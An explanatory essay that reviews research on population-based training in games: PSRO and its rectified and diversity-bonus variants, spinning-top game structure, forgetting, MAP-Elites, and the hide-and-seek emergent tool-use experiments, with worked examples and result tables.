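Rectified PSRO finds no new strategy and stops, even though X beats every mixture of the three moves by 0.4. Removing the opponents that beat rock makes rock seem stronger than it is. Rectified PSRO would find X if X won by more than 0.5, whereas ordinary PSRO finds X however small its winning margin.

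Balduzzi and colleagues describe the algorithm in words and write its training objective as a formula, and the two can give different results. The counterexample uses the description in words, which fixes each learner's opponents in advance. The formula counts the new strategy's losses as zero. Taken literally, it gives X a score of 0.4 against the full mixture and each ordinary move only 1/3, so an exact search would find X. The two versions agree when training makes only small changes to an existing policy.

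The experimental results are also mixed. Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified PSRO on Colonel Blotto, where two players divide ten coins between three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a related game, differentiable Lotto. With the same number of training steps, rectified PSRO's populations beat those from PSRO, fictitious play and self-play. McAleer and colleagues measured exploitability in random games with 60 strategies, where rectified PSRO rarely got close to an equilibrium. It also failed to reach low exploitability in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards.

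These results are compatible because a population can beat those that rival algorithms produce and still lose to a strategy that none of the algorithms found. Missing X is the more serious failure for the claim about repetition, since the method stops at the same three moves that self-play cycles through. Perez Nieves and colleagues add that the developers of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, found it more important to fix weaknesses than to amplify strengths.

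The Blotto experiment suggests that keeping old policies can be useful. Self-play did worst when the researchers judged it by its final agent alone. When they kept every agent it had produced, that population slightly outperformed those from PSRO and fictitious play, though not the one from rectified PSRO. In Lotto, self-play still came last when every agent was kept, but by a smaller margin.

### The spinning top

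RPS-X has one cycle and one strategy above it. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people play for enjoyment have a similar structure on a much larger scale. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. It is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

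They measured the width with Nash clustering. This procedure finds the equilibrium of the whole payoff matrix and puts every strategy with positive weight into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process with the rest. In RPS-X, the first cluster is X and the second is rock, paper and scissors. Adding a move that always forfeits would create a third cluster of one, so the widths would be 1, 3 and 1, a small example of the spinning-top shape.

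The researchers applied this to small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, two kinds of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and AlphaStar's population of StarCraft agents. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so they had to work with a sample. For each board game, they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far the programs looked ahead and how they made random choices. They included programs that tried to lose, because ordinary players would leave the lowest skill levels almost empty. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at intermediate skill levels.

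There are many more ways to be mediocre than to be very strong or very weak. Very strong players have few good options, and a player has to be quite consistent to lose to everyone. Mediocre players make different mistakes for each other to exploit, and one opening may do well against another but badly against a third.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that some cycles are enormous. Two Go programs could use the opening to exchange identification numbers, encoded in the order in which they place stones on their own halves of the board. Each half has 180 available points, enough to encode about 1,000 binary digits. Each program then looks up the two numbers in a shared table and plays to win or resigns accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2^1000 strategies.

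These programs cooperate in deciding who loses, so the proof is little evidence of whether a program trying to win would enter such a cycle. The proof does show that nobody could list every cycle in Go. In tic-tac-toe, the researchers found that the same construction produces much shorter cycles when the players look further ahead, which is consistent with the idea that more skilled players have fewer arbitrary choices to make.

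Not every game has the top shape. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player has to mix over many ways of dividing the coins. Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, showed a similar pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues describe such games as designed more for study than for play. That is a fair description of Kuhn poker, but popular games also involve bluffing and simultaneous choices, which is a good reason to expect that some games require more variety at high skill levels.

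The StarCraft result also needs caution because its data came from 900 agents produced by AlphaStar's training. Later agents had trained to beat the early ones, which had never trained to defend against them, so the early agents looked as if they were trying to lose. The paper acknowledges that the result therefore shows the shape of AlphaStar's population, and not necessarily that of StarCraft.

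### How large the population has to be

If the spinning-top picture is right, the number of opponents a learner needs depends on its position in the top. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the training population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher cluster. In RPS-X, for example, only X beats rock, paper and scissors.

They tested the effect of population size by running a procedure on the payoff matrices. It starts with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest with a new one that beats the population on average. If several qualify, it picks the weakest, to avoid making progress look too easy.

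In RPS-X, the outcome of this procedure depends on the number of places in the population. With one place, it cycles through rock, paper and scissors. With two, it repeatedly adds X and then drops it. For example, rock and paper lead to X, which replaces rock. Scissors then beats the pair of paper and X on average, winning 1 against paper and losing 0.4 to X, and replaces paper. Rock beats the pair of X and scissors in the same way and replaces X, which is now the oldest member. With three places, rock, paper and scissors lead to X, which stays because no remaining move beats the new population on average.

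Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar threshold in most of their real games. Small populations cycled, somewhat larger ones cycled at a higher level of skill, and populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies. A population of one was enough in an artificial game where strategies were simply ranked, while no population size stopped the cycling in a purely cyclic game. Because the simulations chose from lists of existing strategies, they test how many strategies a population must keep, but not whether a neural network could learn the next one.

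The required population size should also fall as agents improve, and a learner that starts with enough skill may avoid the widest part altogether. The researchers suggest that imitating human players or using search can provide that skill. A program that learned from human games may therefore have needed a diverse population much less.

### Evidence from human games

Search programs with different settings may not vary as people do. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) therefore looked for the spinning top in human play. They took records from two online chess sites, sampling 120,000 games a month from the larger one, then calculated Nash clusters and counted three-way cycles. Both measures peaked among players rated between about 1300 and 1700. When they repeated the population experiment, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest strategies.

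The "strategies" in this study are groups of players with similar Elo ratings. Each group mixes many styles of play, and averaging their results hides any cycles between those styles. A cycle in the data means, roughly, that one group beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The count treats any average above zero as a win, so near-even results between groups with neighbouring ratings could produce cycles by chance.

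Where two groups had no recorded games against each other, the researchers used the result predicted by the groups' Elo ratings. Elo predictions are always transitive, and missing games are more likely at the extremes, where there are fewer players. This step could therefore make cycles look more concentrated in the middle of the rating range. Most players also have mid-range ratings, which makes it hard to separate the difficulty of the game from the distribution of the data.

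Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that large, diverse populations are necessary to train effective chess programs. Their evidence is too indirect to support this, because they trained no chess programs and AlphaZero had already reached superhuman strength at chess through self-play. AlphaZero's success can be consistent with the spinning-top account because it also used search, but then the need for a large population depends on the rest of the system.

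*JiangJun* (2023), a smaller study of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games. It also gives an example of a cycle among saved versions of an AlphaZero-style program. The cycle is more direct evidence for the claim about self-play, but one example does not show how often such cycles occur or how much they slow training.

### Forgetting

The self-play learner in RPS-X returns to rock because rock is the best response to scissors. It would do so even with a perfect memory of every earlier game. Neural networks have a separate problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new makes the network worse at what it learned before.

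A network stores all of its behaviour in the same adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to improve results against current opponents, so the network can lose a skill that those opponents never make it use. Suppose a StarCraft agent learns to defend against an early attack, and its opponents then stop using that attack. After enough training on other problems, the agent may defend badly again. The early attack would then start winning again, and the agent would have to relearn the defence.

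Forgetting can produce a cycle even where the game does not require one. A single policy might be able to handle both the early attack and everything that came later, but training leaves it with only the most recent skills. Yang and colleagues argue that forgetting also worsens cycles already present in a game. AlphaStar's developers measured forgetting directly in StarCraft.

Stored opponents help with both problems. A saved policy that still attacks early rewards the learner for maintaining its defence, and the saved policy cannot lose any skills because its network no longer changes. The opponent is useful here because it is old, and it doesn't have to be especially different from the others as long as it still uses the attack.

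Experiments with parallel versions of PSRO suggest that keeping opponents fixed matters too. Lanctot and colleagues had proposed training a sequence of policies at once, each against the ones before it, while all of them keep learning. McAleer and colleagues found that this rarely converged in random games with 60 strategies, because changes in the early policies kept disturbing the later ones. It did converge if the learning rate fell gradually, which let the early policies settle. Their method, Pipeline PSRO, also trains several policies at once but freezes the earliest one when it stops improving. It came close to an equilibrium in every random game they tried.

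### The cost of old opponents

In a game that depends mostly on skill, playing against old opponents can waste a lot of time. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a learner gets almost no signal from an opponent it nearly always beats. Under the Elo formula, a small improvement raises the chance of winning, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 against an equal opponent and about 0.01 against one rated 800 points lower, which the learner already beats 99% of the time. The same improvement is therefore about 25 times harder to detect in the results.

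This is a good argument against choosing uniformly from a long history, but a weaker one against PSRO with Nash weights. In a fully transitive game, the equilibrium consists of the best policy alone, so PSRO trains against that policy, which is a form of self-play. PSRO must still fill in the payoff matrix, which takes 4,950 different pairings for 100 policies. The weights also don't show whether an old policy that currently has no weight will be needed later to prevent forgetting.

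A harder objection is that there may be too many strategies to store. Yang and colleagues themselves say that building a library of all possible policies can become an "endless task". Even in rock-paper-scissors, PSRO has to collect all three moves, because the equilibrium uses all of them. In a game with cycles as long as those in Go, the same approach would be infeasible if the learner had to collect every strategy in them.

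*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that double oracle can take an enormous number of rounds even without cycles. In one game, two players each choose a number, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The highest number is the best choice. But the best response to any lower number is the next one up, so double oracle climbs one step at a time. If the players choose their numbers through 20 binary decisions, there are more than a million numbers, and a random start typically leaves hundreds of thousands of steps.

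As in RPS-X, a large win against the current opponent draws the learner away from a strategy that is better overall. Keeping all the old opponents does not help here, because training against any of them leads to the same next step. The learner would do better to try a number far from those it already has, which is a reason to value novelty separate from the argument about cycles.

These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle and its relatives usually find strong strategies in only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list. McAleer and colleagues suggest that much of a large game consists of weak moves that the population can ignore. Their Pipeline PSRO won 71% of games on average against the existing programs for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and roughly 10^50 possible lines of play. This is good evidence that a learner can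 benefit from a small selection of past strategies, though the programs it beat could not defeat even intermediate human players.

An approximate equilibrium can also take far fewer strategies than an exact one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player picks a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. The number of strategies needed for an exact equilibrium doubles with every extra digit. But after 200 rounds of double oracle, neither player can gain more than about 0.01 by changing strategy, however long the string is.

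Each round still involves training a new policy and testing it against the others, and researchers are trying to reduce that work. Two papers from early 2026, *Simulation-Free PSRO* and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, are about running PSRO with fewer simulated games or none.

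## Whether a more diverse population is harder to beat

PSRO produces different policies even without an explicit reward for diversity, because it trains each new policy as a reply to an equilibrium mixture of the existing ones. Researchers who want more variety usually add such a reward during training. They hope that a more diverse population will also be less exploitable, which is Yang and colleagues' third claim.

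A diversity reward with the right weight lowers exploitability in several small games, but the result also depends on how the reward measures diversity and how long training lasts. Some additions to a population make it more diverse by a reasonable measure but no harder to exploit.

### Adding a bonus to the best response

In ordinary PSRO, the new policy trains only to score well against opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture. Perez Nieves and colleagues have it maximise this instead:

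score against the mixture + w × diversity of the population once the new policy joins

The diversity measure here is expected cardinality, and other methods substitute a different one. The weight w sets how much score to trade for a more diverse population.

Suppose the population contains rock, paper and scissors. The candidates are a second rock, the move X that beats each of the three by 0.4, and a move that always forfeits and so loses to everything by 1.

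| New policy | Score against an even mixture | Diversity with it added | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rock | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| X | 0.4 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 4.70 |
| Forfeit | −1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

(The members of the population play one another here, so the new policy also joins the list of opponents. That makes the diversity figures higher than they would be against a fixed list.)

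The learner selects X at any weight below about 1.6, including zero, which is equivalent to ordinary PSRO. At a weight of 2, it selects the move that loses every game.

PSRO would not need the bonus to avoid repeating itself if training always found an exact best response. Yao and colleagues prove that, until the population can reproduce an equilibrium, at least one player's best response lies outside the mixtures of policies already in the population. The bonus is more useful when training is approximate and tends to settle on a policy close to an existing one, or when several responses score about the same.

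It isn't obvious how the weight on diversity should change over time. Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that a diverse version of fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the weight shrinks to zero. In one of their PSRO experiments, the weight instead rose from almost 0 to almost 0.7 over 50 rounds, with the rest going to the score, so diversity ended up counting for more than twice as much as winning.

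### Fifty policies from a table of 888

Perez Nieves and colleagues ran their largest set of experiments on payoff tables from 28 games, which Czarnecki and colleagues had collected for their work on spinning tops. One table holds the results of 888 AlphaStar policies playing one another at StarCraft. The method of Perez Nieves and colleagues did at least as well as self-play, PSRO, Pipeline PSRO and rectified PSRO on every table, and its exploitability came close to zero on almost all of them. On the AlphaStar table, it came close to zero with fewer than 50 policies, while the other methods levelled off at higher exploitability.

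The algorithm in this experiment searched a fixed table and trained no new StarCraft agents. It found a best response by checking which of the 888 rows scored highest. Exploitability close to zero therefore means that none of those 888 policies could gain much against the final mixture, though a new StarCraft agent trained to beat that mixture might gain a lot. Members of the population could also be mixtures of several rows, so "50 policies" does not necessarily mean 50 AlphaStar agents.

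The bonus also worked differently here from the formula above. In each round, the algorithm had a 15% chance of choosing the row that added most to diversity and otherwise chose the best response, rather than weighing both criteria for each row. None of the competing methods added a random row 15% of the time, so the comparison cannot separate the value of diversity from the value of occasionally choosing something other than the best response.

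The researchers believe the other methods levelled off because they kept finding strategies they already had. This is surprising in a finite table, because PSRO with exact best responses has to keep adding new rows until it reaches an equilibrium. The cause may be the approximations, such as moving a policy only halfway towards the chosen row in each training step. If so, the bonus was compensating for imperfect training, which would still be useful because training in large games is always imperfect.

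Another test suggests that the choice of measure matters. The researchers built a game with 150 strategies, 25 of them particularly bad, and replaced expected cardinality with a simpler measure of the overall size of the payoffs. The simpler measure kept selecting bad strategies, because heavy losses are large payoffs too. Expected cardinality might select one bad strategy, but the others would then be too similar to it to be worth adding.

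The other two games did involve searching for new strategies. In the first, a strategy is a point on a plane with seven humps arranged in a ring. The closer the point is to the centre of a hump, the more weight the player puts on that hump. Each hump beats three of the others and loses to three, as in a larger rock-paper-scissors, and players are also rewarded for having more total weight than their opponent. A good population therefore needs policies near all seven humps. PSRO and rectified PSRO got stuck before finding them all, while the diverse version found them and brought exploitability almost to zero. This is a clear success, but the rules of this game make variety necessary.

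The second was Colonel Blotto with ten coins and three areas. A diverse PSRO player ended up less exploitable than either an ordinary PSRO player or a rectified one. This is a very small game, with only 66 ways to divide the coins.

### The best mixture a population contains

Researchers usually judge PSRO by the exploitability of the population's equilibrium mixture, which can make a population look worse than it is. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock and paper, its equilibrium is all paper, and scissors gains 1 per game against it. But a player who mixes the same two strategies, choosing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, loses an average of 1/3 per game to either paper or scissors, and beats rock.

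Yao and colleagues therefore use population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the safest mixture that the population can produce:

PE(population) = min over mixtures σ of exploitability(σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of a population's safest mixture is 1 for rock alone, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three moves. Adding a policy can never raise this value, because the safest mixture need not include the new policy. But the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture can rise from one round to the next.

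The paper's main objection is that the gamescape, the set of payoff rows that a player can produce by mixing policies, depends on which opponents are in the table. Perez Nieves and colleagues had proved that their bonus enlarges the gamescape, and other methods also aimed to enlarge it. The policy hull, which is the set of mixtures of the policies themselves, doesn't depend on the opponents.

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. One of their counterexamples is rock paper scissors with three extra moves for player one, which I will call strong rock, strong paper and strong scissors. Each beats the ordinary move of the same name and otherwise scores the same as that move. Player two has only the ordinary moves.

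| Player one's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Player one's population contains the first three policies. Player two's contains rock, paper and an even mix of the two, so none of its policies ever plays scissors.

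Strong scissors scores the same as ordinary scissors against these opponents, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged. The half-and-half policy produces a new payoff row, at a squared distance of 0.19 from the gamescape. A bonus for enlarging the gamescape would therefore favour the half-and-half policy.

Adding the half-and-half policy would be the wrong choice. With the original three policies, player one can guarantee an average of 0.2 against any opponent by playing scissors 40% of the time, strong rock 40% and strong paper 20%. The half-and-half policy doesn't raise this guarantee, because strong rock does at least as well against every move. Adding strong scissors instead lets player one guarantee 1/3 by playing the three strong moves equally often.

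Population exploitability also accounts for player two, who loses 1 per game to strong paper because the population has no scissors. It is half the difference between that loss and player one's guarantee, or (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.40 for the original population. It stays at 0.40 when the half-and-half policy is added but falls to 0.33 with strong scissors. The gamescape does not show that strong scissors is the better candidate, because its advantage appears only against a move that no current opponent plays.

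### Rewarding distance from the policy hull

Yao and colleagues respond with PSD-PSRO, where PSD stands for policy space diversity. Its bonus is the distance between the new policy and the nearest mixture in the policy hull, so it can reward a policy for playing differently even if its results resemble those of earlier policies.

The definition of that distance uses each policy's sequence form, which lists, for every action at every decision point, the probability that the policy's own choices lead there. If a poker policy bets half the time and then calls a raise 20% of the time, the entry for the call is 0.1, whatever the opponent does. In practice, the training program plays games and averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two policies' action probabilities in the situations that come up. It compares the policy with only a sample of mixtures from the hull and uses the nearest,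 so it can overestimate how new the policy is.

This measurement uses games against the current equilibrium mixture, so differences in situations that those opponents rarely reach count for little, and part of the original problem returns. The theory assumes that the opponent in these games takes every possible action at least occasionally.

Yao and colleagues prove that adding the policy that maximises score plus bonus enlarges the policy hull as long as population exploitability is above zero. Once no such policy can enlarge the hull, the population contains a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The result applies to two-player zero-sum games in which players remember everything they have seen and done. It also requires solving the training problem exactly in every round, which neural networks do not do.

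Ordinary PSRO already converges in finite games with exact best responses, so the theorem mostly shows that adding this bonus preserves convergence. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds this takes.

The paper also argues that a larger policy hull means lower population exploitability, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* repeats the argument. The proof shows only that enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability. This is weak support for diversity, because adding a policy that always forfeits cannot raise it either. In the counterexample, adding the half-and-half policy also enlarges the policy hull, since player one had no ordinary rock, but population exploitability stays at 0.40.

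Distance from the hull does better than the gamescape in that example, because strong scissors is an entirely new move while the other candidate is half strong rock. But ordinary rock would score just as high as strong scissors on this measure, even though it would add nothing.

Zhang and Sandholm's number-picking game shows that a guarantee of eventual convergence can be of little use. The highest number beats every other number by at least 1, so population exploitability stays at 1 or more until the population contains it, then drops to 0. If each number counts as a separate action, all the unused numbers are equally far from the policy hull, so the diversity bonus gives the learner no reason to skip ahead. The next number up still scores best against the current opponent.

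### How well the remedy worked

Yao and colleagues tested PSD-PSRO on four kinds of game. One was Goofspiel, in which two players bid for prize cards by secretly choosing cards from identical hands, using each card only once.

| Game | Competing methods | Result for PSD-PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 888 AlphaStar policies | PSRO, Pipeline PSRO, rectified PSRO, and the methods of Perez Nieves and Liu and their colleagues | Lower exploitability and population exploitability |
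| Seven humps | The same five | Lowest final exploitability |
| Leduc poker | PSRO, Pipeline PSRO, rectified PSRO | Lower exploitability and population exploitability |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | The same three | Lower exploitability |
| Goofspiel, 8 cards | The same three | Won 57.8% against PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO and 64.2% against rectified PSRO |

The two methods with competing diversity bonuses were tested only in the first two games, where each player makes a single decision. One could not handle reinforcement learning, and the code for the other was not available for complex games. The evidence that the policy hull is a better target than the gamescape therefore comes from very simple games. Eight-card Goofspiel was too large to calculate exploitability in every round, so its results are win rates, which do not show how the winner would do against the opponent best able to exploit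 it.

The most useful evidence comes from varying only the weight of the bonus. A weight of 0 gives ordinary PSRO.

| Weight | Exploitability in Leduc poker | Exploitability with seven humps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.409 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 | |
| 0.5 | 0.356 | |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.017 |
| 3 | | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.037 |
| 10 | | 0.043 |
| 50 | | 0.082 |

This is good evidence that the bonus itself can lower exploitability. In Leduc poker, every weight from 0.1 to 2 helped, so the tuning didn't have to be exact. But a weight of 5 was worse than no bonus, while in the seven-hump game a weight of 50 was still far better than no bonus. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the weight in a new game. Trying several values multiplies the compute needed for training, and a fair comparison with ordinary PSRO should include that extra compute.

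### Comparisons from 2026

An outside test gave less encouraging results. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, ran PSRO and PSD-PSRO on Goofspiel with 13 cards, giving each method the same number of game steps. They were promoting a third method of their own, but had no obvious stake in which of these two did better. They tried four ways of weighting the opponents, including AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics, which both calculate the weights from models of evolution. The figures are estimates of population exploitability, averaged over four runs:

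| Weighting of opponents | Halfway, no bonus | Halfway, with bonus | End, no bonus | End, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The version with the bonus was behind in all four comparisons halfway through training, but ahead in three by the end. This pattern makes sense if the bonus reduces strength early on and the extra variety becomes useful later. It also means that whether the bonus helps depends on when training stops. With Nash weights, which Yao and colleagues had used, the version with the bonus never caught up, although the final gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The weight of the bonus was 0.03 throughout, and another value might have done better.

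The researchers' own method, Global PSRO, reached 0.046. In each round it trains candidate replies to 16 mixtures of the population, estimates what population exploitability would be after adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the strongest attacker found while making that estimate. Having varied candidates and selecting among them both helped in smaller games, where performance fell sharply if the researchers chose a candidate at random or considered only the reply to the usual mixture.

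Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a diversity bonus to the training of the candidates. It helped most in Leduc poker, and the gains elsewhere were small or inconsistent. Using diversity to train candidates seems more sensible than using it to decide which ones join the population, because a merely unusual candidate can still fail the second test. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, ordinary PSRO with Nash weights was sometimes slightly better than the full method.

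Changing the opponents can also lower exploitability without a diversity bonus. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, an AI coding system, to repeatedly rewrite the rule that PSRO uses to weight its population, then simplified the result by hand. Both the simplified and unsimplified versions ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12, although AlphaEvolve had optimised the unsimplified version on four of the 18. The study compared them only with standard weighting rules, so it does not show whether a diversity bonus would have done better or added anything.

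Li and colleagues computed best responses and exploitability exactly, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 situations that the players could tell apart. In 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues had to train attackers instead, and a weak attacker makes a population look safer than it is. This could distort comparisons of diversity in particular, because an attacker may find it harder to learn to beat a varied mixture even if a winning reply exists. A low exploitability estimate might therefore partly reflect the attacker's difficulty in learning. Training several kinds of attacker against each finished population, with much more compute, would help to rule this out.

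## How agents discover niche skills

Yang and colleagues' second claim is that diversity helps agents discover niche skills, which are useful only against certain opponents or in certain situations. Training can miss such a skill even if it would make the agent stronger. The usual argument for diversity is that a varied population gives unpromising strategies time to develop, though agents in the best-known example, a game of hide-and-seek, learned a series of new skills without such a population.

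### Why training can miss a useful skill

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for its average result. Suppose a StarCraft agent wins half its games with a standard opening. An early attack, played well, would win 90% of games against the one opponent in ten who neglects defence, but only 40% against everyone else. An agent that attacked early in every game would win 45% of them, so training favours the standard opening.

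The agent would do better to scout first and attack only careless opponents, a strategy that would win 54% of games. But it has to learn the attack before it can use it selectively, and its early attempts may lose to every opponent. If they do, training makes the agent use the attack less often before it has become good at it.

This problem could disappear if careless opponents became more common. With these numbers, the attack does better than the standard opening once more than one opponent in five neglects defence. An agent can also learn the finished skill from human games, as AlphaStar did. Otherwise, something in training has to keep the agent practising the attack while it is still losing.

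### Keeping weak strategies as stepping stones

A weak strategy may be worth keeping because a later change could turn it into a strong one. Researchers call such strategies stepping stones. If a search keeps only its current best strategy, it can get stuck when every small change makes that strategy worse.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search ignores performance and looks for solutions that behave differently from those it has already found. It does not discard a clumsy early attack for losing, but it also does not select for stronger versions of that attack.

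Quality-diversity methods search for solutions that are both varied and good by making each solution compete only with others that behave similarly. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compare the goal to wanting both fast ants and fast cheetahs, since no ants would remain if every animal had to race a cheetah.

MAP-Elites, the standard method of this kind, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found for each. After creating some initial solutions, it repeats four steps:

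1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Make a changed copy.
3. Test the copy, recording its score and its behaviour.
4. Store the copy if the cell for that behaviour is empty or if it beats the solution already there.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), for example, used MAP-Elites to search for programs that play Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The grid's two axes were the number of processes a program starts and the amount of memory it uses. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the changed copies of programs. In each round, the search looked for a program that could defeat the winners of all the earlier rounds.

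When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, so that every new program competed with the best one so far, the search did worse, especially in later rounds. This supports the argument for stepping stones, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Each round's opponents are the winners of earlier rounds, so the two versions may have faced different opponents after the first round. The single-cell version also kept only one program to build on. Comparing the grid with a randomly chosen collection of the same size would test whether the programs had to behave differently or whether having many was enough.

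This approach protects variety among candidate programs during the search. It does not require varied opponents, and using them does not guarantee that weak candidates survive.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in simulated arenas. Each arena had randomly placed walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

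Each game, or episode, lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earned a reward during this period. After that, each hider received a reward of 1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the arena. They received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

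Six stages of play emerged:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and climb in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
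| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes as well before building | Later |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible because an agent could grab the box it stood on and still push itself along, carrying the box with it.

Ramp use is an example of a niche skill. It helps little while hiders are running around in the open, but a lot once most of them hide in forts. By learning to build forts, the hiders made a rare situation common, so the average reward began to favour climbing, and the seekers did not need a protected group of ramp specialists. This only works if opponents keep creating the right situation for long enough for the skill to develop. Box surfing took about another 270 million episodes to appear after the hiders began to lock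 away the ramps.

In the default setup, the agents took 34 hours and 132 million episodes to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the rounded figures in the table. Each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged.

Training also used a second network that predicted future rewards from the state of the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When the researchers limited this network's input to what each agent could see, the agents learned no skills beyond ramp use with the same amount of computation.

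### Comparing competition with curiosity

The researchers also trained agents using intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration for its own sake. One version counted visits to each state and rewarded agents for reaching rarely visited ones. When a "state" included only the positions of the boxes, a single agent learned to move around the arena and move boxes a lot. When it included everything the agents could observe, they moved around much less, and the drop in box movement was especially large. A more advanced method, random network distillation, did only slightly better with full observations.

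Movement is a crude measure of skill, but the result shows how strongly the choice of which behavioural differences to count affects the outcome. Designers of a MAP-Elites grid have to make the same choice. In hide-and-seek, competition made some differences matter, so nobody had to specify that climbing a ramp was more interesting than spinning a box.

The researchers tested whether the skills were useful elsewhere by training the agents further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that had first trained on count-based exploration and with agents that started from scratch.

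| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploration agents |
| Lock a box and return to the start | Better than both |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Better than both |
| Build a shelter around an object | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

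Three better results out of five, all by small margins, are modest support for general skills. Oddly, agents that had spent millions of games building shelters were slower to learn the shelter task. The researchers suspect that training had tangled the skills together in the network, which made them hard to reuse.

They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning. But on the two building tasks, agents that had not yet learned to use tools did about as well as later ones. Agents were best at counting hidden boxes in the first stage and got worse afterwards. Learning new skills in the game did not reliably give agents broader ability.

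### What produced the six stages

Yang and colleagues cite hide-and-seek as support for diversity, but every agent in the main hide-and-seek experiments used the same policy network. The agents learned through ordinary self-play and needed no population-based training. Giving each agent separate network parameters still produced all six stages but required more experience. This result gives no sign that having more policies helped, although it isn't a proper test of a diverse population because nothing rewarded the separate policies for being different.

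Variation in the arena seems to have mattered more. The researchers kept the batch size fixed and removed different kinds of randomness:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
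| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, all six stages appeared even when the teams and boxes did not vary. Without walls, four stages appeared when the team size varied and only two when it was fixed. In two of the two-stage cases, hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as movable shields.

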